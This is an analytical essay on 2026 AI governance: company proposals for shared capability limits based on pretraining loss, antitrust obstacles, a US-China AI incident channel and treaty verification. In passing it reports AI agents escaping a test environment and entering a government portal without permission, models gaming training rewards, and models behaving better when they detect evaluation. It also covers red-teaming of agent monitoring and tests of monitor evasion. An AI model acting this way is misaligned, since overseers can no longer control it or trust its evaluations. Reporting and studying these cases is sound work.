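On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, a much older kind of law that normally restricts the sale of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models came back on 1 July. Ten days before the withdrawal, Trump had signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model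 Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

The withdrawal shows that the government can take a model off the market within days. But an agreement needs rules that companies can read in advance, and the administration kept its framework secret. In September the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it. The Information (2026) reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. A company that doesn't know what triggers a withdrawal can't do much to avoid one, and its rivals can't tell whether officials would treat them the same way.

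### What has happened since the signing

Anthropic has taken the clearest public steps under the accord. Besides METR, it is working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. It has also held early talks with Hugging Face, among others. These steps are at most partly due to the accord, because Amodei had promised embedded evaluators before the White House meeting.

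Other signatories have let outsiders in for shorter projects. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents. They found several in the system as it was up to 21 July, before the accord. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. METR lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments, but not xAI or Nvidia.

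The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could eventually give auditors something definite to check. Until the standards exist and apply to everyone, openness may put a company at a disadvantage. METR was able to publicly criticise Anthropic's risk report because Anthropic had let it read the private version. A competitor that kept its estimates private would have avoided such criticism.

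## Proposals by AI companies for shared limits on capability

In November 2026 leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed limits on AI capability, which the White House accord had left out. They agree that AI should not improve itself without human control, but they disagree about what a limit should measure. Neither company has named a level of capability at which it would stop.

### Why companies rarely slow down alone

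A frontier developer that slows down alone loses customers to rivals with better models. It may also lose researchers who want to work on the most advanced systems, and investors who expect it to lead. Suppose two companies each sell $10 billion of AI a month, and a fifth of a company's customers leave when its rival has a clearly better model. If one company delays its next model by three months while its rival does not, it loses $6 billion in sales to that rival. If both delay, neither takes customers from the other, and each loses only the extra sales that a better model would have brought. A company may therefore refuse to slow down alone but welcome a common rule if it expects its rivals to comply.

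Companies will accept some competitive disadvantage on their own. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay training its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

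Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also spread good practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. But he admits that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad trade-off, because rivals copy Anthropic's speed as well as its safety practices, and Anthropic's safety standard is still "woefully inadequate".

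### The November proposals

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and look for signs of misbehaviour. He expects today's methods of checking models to work less well as models improve, partly because models will more often notice that they are being tested.

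In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) also published OpenAI's own losses for the first time, acknowledging that they would help competitors judge the company's progress. Sam Altman (2026) had laid the groundwork for such a proposal in April, when he wrote in *Our principles* that OpenAI expected periods when it would have to solve serious safety problems with governments and other developers before proceeding.

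OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Greg Brockman signed on 30 November, turned the idea into two principles: there should be limits on how far AI exceeds human ability, and developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the reasoning that even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

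OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Evaluators might test this by telling a model to sabotage some of its tasks secretly and counting how often the monitors notice. The negotiators of the 1963 test ban also based their limit on what they could monitor, but they knew fairly well what they could detect. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses OpenAI's principles as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is too harsh if someone independent decides when a limit may loosen, but OpenAI has not said who would decide.

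Amodei's second essay, which he published the same day, turns to legislation. It sets out five principles:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. They must test the models and submit to audits.
3. They must admit embedded evaluators.
4. Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors with little human involvement.
5. Government and industry must pace the frontier as a whole.

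The first three resemble duties in the accord and in existing state laws, while the last two would restrict development itself. Amodei still opposes a pause. He considers it infeasible and undesirable because he believes AI has great benefits and authoritarian countries must not build it first. He wants federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

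One form of speed limit would make a company wait a set number of days before using a new internal model for research on AI capabilities, which would give evaluators time to test it. If a company needs 60 days to build each new generation with the help of the last, a 30-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 90 days and slow progress by a third. If AI later cut the 60 days to 10, the same wait would slow progress by three-quarters. A fixed wait would therefore slow the fastest progress most, though researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime.

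### What pretraining loss measures

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing code, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Pretraining loss measures only the result of the first stage.

To measure it, developers give the model text that it hasn't seen and record the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*N, the loss is

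*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*N) / *N*

and perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*.

Suppose a text has two tokens, and a weak model gives them probabilities of 50% and 25%. Its loss is 1.04 and its perplexity is 2.8, so on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A better model gives them 80% and 50%, for a loss of 0.46 and a perplexity of 1.6.

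On OpenAI's test text, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

OpenAI may reach that range soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. In November OpenAI had an internal model with a loss of 0.732. If the faster rate continued, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months, which would leave little time to negotiate a common limit below today's level.

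Loss is an attractive measure of capability because it sums up broad ability in one number and keeps falling after models have reached the top scores on ordinary tests. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so it could give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for.

Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) supports this last point with an argument from information theory. It estimates that a model can learn about three bits from each token in pretraining, but less than one bit from 10,000 tokens of reinforcement learning on long tasks. Pretraining covers nearly everything people write about, so it can produce skills that developers did not aim for, while reinforcement learning mostly deepens skills they chose to train. The essay acknowledges that this is a hypothesis and that the information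 a model could learn isn't always useful.

Comparing companies is harder than tracking one company over time. Suppose two equally good models read the same sentence, and the logarithms in the formula add up to −12 for each. The loss is 1.2 if a company splits the sentence into 10 tokens, but 0.8 if it splits it into 15. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but the companies would also have to use the same test text. OpenAI tests on its own private code, which competitors might train on if OpenAI shared it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), also by Mowshowitz, notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small, and that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the sudden acceleration is partly measurement error.

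### Kaplan's three objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praises Pachocki for publishing the figures and adds Anthropic's own. Loss fell from 0.313 for Anthropic's first Claude model in 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, its strongest public model, and 0.225 for an internal model from November. The two companies measure loss on different text and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared. Both curves fall much faster in 2026. In August Anthropic already had an unreleased model at 0.238, almost level with Fable 5.2. A limit that applied only at release would therefore come too late to control what a company uses internally.

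Kaplan's first objection to a limit based on loss is that it misses what reinforcement learning adds. To show this, he compares loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. These figures from his reply come from 机器之心:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
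| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 was more capable. A low loss shows that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but a model with a high loss may still be capable.

Independent data support Kaplan. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, about when developers turned to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4o and o3, so it did not reflect the speedup. In 2026, OpenAI's loss fell several times faster without a comparable acceleration in the index. The objection applies less strongly to Pachocki's actual proposal, since he also wanted limits based on "other measurements".

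Kaplan also argues that developers could easily game the measure. Under a limit, a company would want its loss to look high. It could change the last steps of pretraining, or train the model partly towards some other goal, in ways that raise the loss but hardly affect the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the company would lose almost nothing by doing this. By contrast, to lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie. An embedded evaluator could stop a company from choosing a convenient test text, but might not recognise a training decision made only to raise the loss.

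Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a scoring mistake in one of them can teach a model to pursue high scores by the wrong means. Kaplan compares four recent models that went through the second stage of training at the same time. Their misalignment scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

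Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing tests, so it may have behaved better only because it knew it was being evaluated. Better pretraining also carries a risk, because OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitors to improve along with the models.

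### Kaplan's alternative measures

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) lists a capability index for finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic would also track how much of that research still involves people. Embedded evaluators, whom both companies have now promised to admit, would check the figures.

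These measures relate more directly to the danger, but they are harder to use as limits. Evaluators can't score the final model until the company has finished training it. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic had a wide range of uncertainty, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

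In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) instead propose limiting what companies do with their computers. Companies would log every job, and auditors would check what share of computing went to improving capabilities. In their illustration, pacing cuts that share from 66% to 20%, while 51% of computing goes to serving customers. They concede that a simple version would not withstand determined cheating, but think extra checks could keep the error to about 6%. It would still be hard to decide which research counts as improving capabilities, because much safety work also makes models more useful.

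### Antitrust law

AI companies that agree to slow down together may break the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law has a similar rule. American courts normally condemn an agreement that only fixes prices or restricts output, without considering its benefits. They weigh the benefits and harms of many other agreements, including most technical standards. It is unclear how they would treat a shared limit on AI capability, but such a limit would be a promise between rivals not to offer a better product.

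Safety is a weak defence against antitrust charges. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's argument that competition would endanger the public by leading to unsafe work. The case for pacing AI development rests on a very similar argument. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies would have a better motive than the carmakers, but they too would be agreeing to hold back a technology.

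Cooperation carries less legal risk when it leaves companies free to compete. They can publish safety research, warn one another about security flaws and agree on how to run a test, as long as they don't use these contacts to coordinate prices or release dates. A shared method of measuring loss is therefore less risky than a shared ceiling on it. A company can also set its own ceiling, and Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as one that companies could adopt individually. But if each company promises to stop only if the others do, a court may treat those promises as an agreement.

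Informal approval from officials does not shield companies from antitrust liability. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that government employees had tacitly approved it. The White House accord therefore probably gives its signatories little protection. The Justice Department can say in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but private plaintiffs can still sue and, if they win, collect three times their losses.

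Congress could protect companies from antitrust liability when they coordinate, as it did in the Defense Production Act, which the government used in 2020 to let medical suppliers work together during the pandemic. Congress could also limit AI capabilities by law, so that companies would not need an agreement with one another. American law generally lets competitors lobby together for such a rule. Amodei's plan for legislation would therefore be safer under antitrust law than the industry standard that Pachocki proposed, though probably slower.

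### Missing terms and missing companies

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, points out that Pachocki gives neither a first limit nor a date for it. Constantin reports that eight days later OpenAI still had not named a number, said who would check compliance, or said what would happen to a company that broke the rule. Compliance with the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests was hard to measure, but both governments knew what they had agreed to. Without a penalty, rivals could respond to a breach only by breaking the limit themselves, as with the accord's audits.

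The choice of number and measure would also decide which company has to stop first. Davidmanheim (2026) observes in the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI. A limit on loss per token would therefore stop Anthropic sooner, and Anthropic would have to argue for an adjustment. OpenAI employees quickly replied that the adjustment would be easy and that they had not yet made a specific proposal. Anthropic's preferred index doesn't obviously favour Anthropic either, since its Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. However, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's as the public gets them.

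A limit that only OpenAI and Anthropic accepted would give other companies time to catch up. A Chinese developer six months behind could catch up if the leaders waited six months. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to slow China down. That argument supports a time-limited delay better than a limit that lasts until researchers solve a hard scientific problem.

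Even if developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, respected a limit on pretraining loss, other people could train those models further with reinforcement learning, which the limit does not cover. The 1963 test ban removed most fallout even though France and China stayed out. A limit on AI might achieve much less without all the leading developers, because a single dangerous system could cause much of the harm the limit was meant to prevent.

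Zach Stein-Perlman's more basic criticism, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, is that companies that stop at a limit can go on discovering better training methods. Those methods could all be put to use at once when the limit ends or if somebody steals them. Evaluators who looked only at finished models could miss this form of breakout. Stein-Perlman would rather cap the computing that companies use for AI research. Davidmanheim would go further and stop all training until developers had agreed on rules.

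## The United States and China: AI talks and an incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Neither country has agreed to limit the AI its companies build. An American company has little reason to stop at a shared ceiling like the one OpenAI proposes if Chinese developers can exceed it, so a lasting limit would probably need the support of both governments.

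### What the governments have put in writing

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan CGAIG, a research centre in Shanghai. The officials issued no joint text. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

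The clearest written commitment came in November 2024, when the White House announced that both leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The commitment doesn't cover AI that analyses radar data or recommends a launch, and neither country has a way to check whether the other is keeping it.

*Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to new AI talks in Beijing in May 2026. In September, days before Xi visited Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The published result is vaguer than Bessent's proposal. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announces a dialogue on "risks and benefits"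 and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, the name the White House says both leaders agreed to use for AI.

China's State Council published almost the same sentences a day later, but wrote "AI" throughout (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The difference in name is harmless, but the White House also did not define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026), which is a bigger problem. It is also unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

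The results of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, were mostly spoken. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails", but does not list them. The next day Bessent told CNBC that both leaders thought humans should take part in any military decision AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

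Bessent's phrase "any military decision" also covers far more than his phrase "major military actions". Under either one, a country would still be keeping its commitment if an officer approved a strike that an AI system had recommended from outdated data.

### How a warning can prevent a crisis

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission. Australia is an American ally and had no reason to suspect an attack by the United States. If an American company's agents broke into the computers of a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might well suspect an attack, and they might retaliate before learning it was an accident.

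Suppose Chinese officials think an attack and an accident are equally likely. Suppose also that the United States would send a message calling the incident an accident 90% of the time if it were one, and 60% of the time if it were an attack. After receiving that message, the officials should still see a 40% chance of an attack. But if the message also lists the hijacked computers and explains how to shut the agents out, which an attacker would rarely reveal, say 5% of the time, the chance of an attack falls to about 5%. A warning is therefore most convincing when it helps the other side defend itself, though a detailed one may also expose secrets about how the company's systems work.

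A channel can also make silence look more suspicious. If Chinese officials expected at least the simple message and none came, the chance of an attack would rise to 80%, even though the American government might be silent only because it didn't know about the incident. California's and New York's laws allow days for reporting, which may be too slow to prevent such a silence.

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) describes other cases, such as an American drone that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. Over the hotline, the American military could tell China that it had not ordered whatever the drone did next. Such a channel does not limit the drones or models either country can build, so neither has to worry that the other will gain by cheating. For that reason, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026)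 classes it as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control.

### The hotline and the rules for warships

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive. The Soviet ambassador in Washington relied on a telegraph company's messenger to collect his messages. The following June, the two governments agreed on a direct link, which used teletype machines rather than telephones and began working in August 1963.

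Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, describes the hotline's use during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, when the superpowers backed opposite sides and exchanged 20 messages. President Johnson used it to assure Soviet leaders that he was trying to restrain Israel. The United States also explained fleet movements that the Soviet Union could have mistaken for preparations to attack, according to The Watch, a military journal. But the hotline also sped up an exchange of threats. Premier Kosygin used it to threaten military action, and Johnson answered by moving the Sixth Fleet towards Syria.

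The hotline agreement also did not specify which events called for a message. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a separate agreement on nuclear accidents that listed some, including missile launches that the other side might misunderstand. Ruhl suggests a similar agreement on AI, under which the United States and China could also notify each other of major training runs. This would go well beyond reporting accidents, since notice of a training run would reveal something about a company's plans.

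The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other for years, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. Under the agreement, captains had to keep clear of the other navy's formations, signal their intentions and stop simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at its ships. Neither navy gave up any ships, but they exchanged information about collisions and met every year to discuss incidents.

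The 1972 agreement was suited to preventing accidents and reckless behaviour, which is also what an AI incident agreement would mostly be for. It could not stop a government that wanted a confrontation. In February 1988, for example, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed in the Black Sea. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, has praised the agreement as a model for managing competition with the United States, and an American government commission on AI proposed a version for autonomous systems.

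### China's record of answering the phone

The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008, but neither has worked reliably in a crisis.

| Year | Incident | Contact |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake | China does not respond to President Clinton's attempts to make contact |
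| 2001 | An American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide near Hainan | China delays contact for more than 12 hours |
| 2009 | Chinese vessels surround an American surveillance ship | Nobody answers at first; officials talk about 24 hours later |
| 2020 | China fears a surprise American attack | An American general reportedly reassures his Chinese counterpart over the defence link |
| 2023 | An American fighter shoots down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refuses the call |

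The first two entries come from China Brief's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines*, the 2020 case from Ruhl, and the other two from Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). China said it refused the 2023 call because the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue. The defence link is also slow by design. After one side requests a call, the other has 48 hours or more to respond, although officials may talk sooner.

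Chinese scholars give reasons for this. Some fear that a dependable hotline would encourage the United States to fly more surveillance missions near China, because it could use the line to defuse any accident. Others describe refusing a call as a way to show resolve. Chinese officers also need permission from political leaders before they discuss anything sensitive. China Brief concludes that silence is deliberate and means that Chinese leaders see no immediate risk of escalation. Assuming this is dangerous for American officials, because Chinese leaders could be wrong, and with fast-moving AI agents they might have only minutes to realize it.

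China does use some lines for quick contact. Officers on its disputed border with India can call each other without the 48-hour wait. This suggests that an AI channel might work better between technical staff authorized in advance to share certain facts than between ministers. The United States and China also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

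### Why the leader and the follower want different terms

Limits on AI itself are much harder to negotiate. Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins". China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. If both governments believe a lead could be decisive, each has more to gain from cheating, so monitoring would have to be better.

Epoch AI has estimated that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average. Suppose both countries are advancing at the same speed. If they agreed on a ceiling at today's American level, American companies would have to stop immediately and Chinese companies would catch up in seven months. If they instead agreed to halve their speed, China would need 14 months to reach today's American level, and the United States would still be ahead by then. The leader should therefore prefer a speed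 limit and the follower a ceiling, even if both worry equally about losing control of AI.

The follower may also accept unequal terms and later reject them. Japan accepted unequal naval limits in 1922, but then demanded equality and left the treaties in 1936.

The two sides would also have different worries about inspection. American companies have more advanced methods to protect, while China may not want to reveal whether it is far behind or has nearly caught up.

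#### Chips and copied models

Since 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep the best AI chips out of China. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that the United States eased some controls, allowing sales of Nvidia's H200, but kept strict limits on high-end chips. Asia Times reported around the time of the May summit that American officials had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the H200. Nvidia had delivered none, because Beijing was urging companies to buy Chinese chips. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that looser controls were still among Xi's main requests in September. The United States tightened them just before the Shenzhen meeting.

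The controls let the United States offer chips in return for inspections, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers help with civilian nuclear energy. But China could use the chips to catch up, and they are hard to take back if the deal collapses. The offer will also lose value as China makes better chips of its own.

A second dispute is over distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale (The Next Web, 2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials defended it in July as a standard technique (Reuters, 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). An American official told Reuters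 that distillation was the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The distillation accusation makes cooperation harder, but it also weakens the common argument that China would overtake the United States if American companies slowed down. If Chinese companies depend heavily on American models, they would find it harder to advance once they had caught up with American companies that had paused. If they don't, they could overtake them, but stopping distillation would then do less to protect the American lead.

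#### Trump's position

Trump has called fears that AI threatens human survival a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China. Chinese state-backed media dismissed Amodei's call to slow down as fearmongering meant to help the United States. On the day of the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, standing next to Trump, Xi said that AI must always stay under human control.

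These positions are compatible with an incident channel, which slows nobody down, but they leave little room for more. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and in Shenzhen Trump again opposed global rules, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. Bessent has been more willing to discuss cooperation. In a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Even sharing test methods could be delicate, because developers can also learn what to train for from a good test for dangerous hacking skills.

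### A joint paper on verification

On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve Chinese and Western researchers on how the two countries could check each other's promises. The paper draws on past cooperation and starts by turning broad goals into claims that someone can check. One such claim could be "we tested this model for biological risks before using it", rather than "we develop AI responsibly". The paper then discusses three approaches, which it presents as complementary.

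Oversight-based verification relies on people and institutions, such as auditors who read a company's records. It can deal with questions that need judgment, but the auditors see secrets, and each country has to trust them. Proof-based verification relies on mathematical evidence. For example, a developer could publish a digital fingerprint of a model when testing it. Anyone could later compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use to check whether the developer had swapped models, without seeing the model itself. Infrastructure-based verification gets its evidence from the chips and data centres that run AI.

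A fingerprint can show that a declared model hasn't changed, but not that a developer has no undeclared models. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem in Iraq before 1991. The approaches therefore have to be used together, and monitoring infrastructure matters most for finding undeclared models.

Shih and colleagues acknowledge that some of these methods are much less mature than others. Their modest practical suggestions are research on verification tools that both countries trust, more testing, and discussions with officials and companies. Joint research makes sense because an inspected country would suspect that a monitoring device built by its rival alone was spying on it, while the rival would suspect that a device built by the inspected country was rigged. The seismologists who prepared for a nuclear test ban set a precedent for such work.

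The two countries have some experience with inspections in finance. For years China kept American regulators from inspecting the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law that could have forced about 200 of those companies off American exchanges, and in 2022 China let the inspectors work in Hong Kong. China gave way once refusing put those listings at risk, but company accounts are much less sensitive than a frontier model.

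### Can an agreement work without trust?

Shlomit Wagman formerly chaired a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that neither government gains if AI escapes human control, even though they disagree about surveillance, censorship and military AI. Wagman suggests they could agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and both pause specified kinds of development if those signs appeared. Verification would not have to be perfect, as long as a cheater was likely enough to be caught and would lose enough by cheating to be deterred.

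The same logic made imperfect monitoring useful in nuclear arms control between superpowers that also distrusted each other. The weak points are the warning signs and the penalty. Even with unusual access to Anthropic, METR could not say precisely how much AI was speeding up the company's research, so the two governments could easily disagree about whether a warning sign had appeared. The United States can penalize China by withholding chips, and China can penalize the United States by withholding rare earths, but both already do this in trade disputes, and a penalty deters cheating only if compliance reliably ends it.

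In September, Amodei proposed to the UN Security Council a more gradual route, beginning with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to make such weapons by any method, so the ban would add little unless governments also built the verification system that Amodei wants as the second step.

Sceptics doubt that the talks will get that far. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' support "produces a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies that can test models, set thresholds and act on the results. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, notes that China has not publicly set out a clear agenda, and fears that competition will overshadow the dialogue. The record since September supports the sceptics so far, because the governments have announced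 a channel without publicly explaining when they would use it. They could answer part of this criticism with little effort by publishing a list of reportable incidents and holding regular test calls. Test calls alone would prove little, however, because American officials found that China answered test calls on the defence link but avoided the difficult calls.

Britain has proposed a wider compact on AI among the G20, the group of large economies that includes the United States and China. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 countries, but no major Western democracy joined. The G20 would bring China and major Western democracies together, along with Japan and South Korea, which are important to the supply of chips and chipmaking equipment. Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips, is not a G20 member.

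An agreement among a larger group could also look less like two rivals setting the rules for everyone else. But the G20 works by consensus, so a compact would still depend on the US and Chinese governments. The G20 also has no inspectors, so others would have to check compliance. The United States hosts the December 2026 summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again, and it has already asked the G20 not to govern AI.

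## A proposed treaty limiting large training runs: how compliance could be checked

Neither the White House accord nor the US-China talks limit how capable an AI model may become. Researchers have designed treaties that would do this indirectly, by limiting the computing power used to train a model. Today's largest training runs need so many chips and so much electricity that other countries might be able to detect them. Smaller runs are much easier to hide, and developers need less computing power each year to reach the same capability.

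### Two designs

Daley describes a US-China agreement under which each country would declare any training run above an agreed size in advance and let the other monitor it. The agreement would not cap training runs. AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records under national law. A joint secretariat would compare their reports with inventories of chips, and could ask for managed access to a site if the figures didn't match. Each government would get advance warning of what the other was about to build. Daley thinks this would appeal only to governments that expect any lead to be temporary, because a country that expects a decisive lead would lose by announcing its progress.

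*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty that would cap training. Its writers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The treaty is meant to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It measures groups of chips against Nvidia's H100, an AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

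| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model that predates the treaty | Banned |
| Running a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

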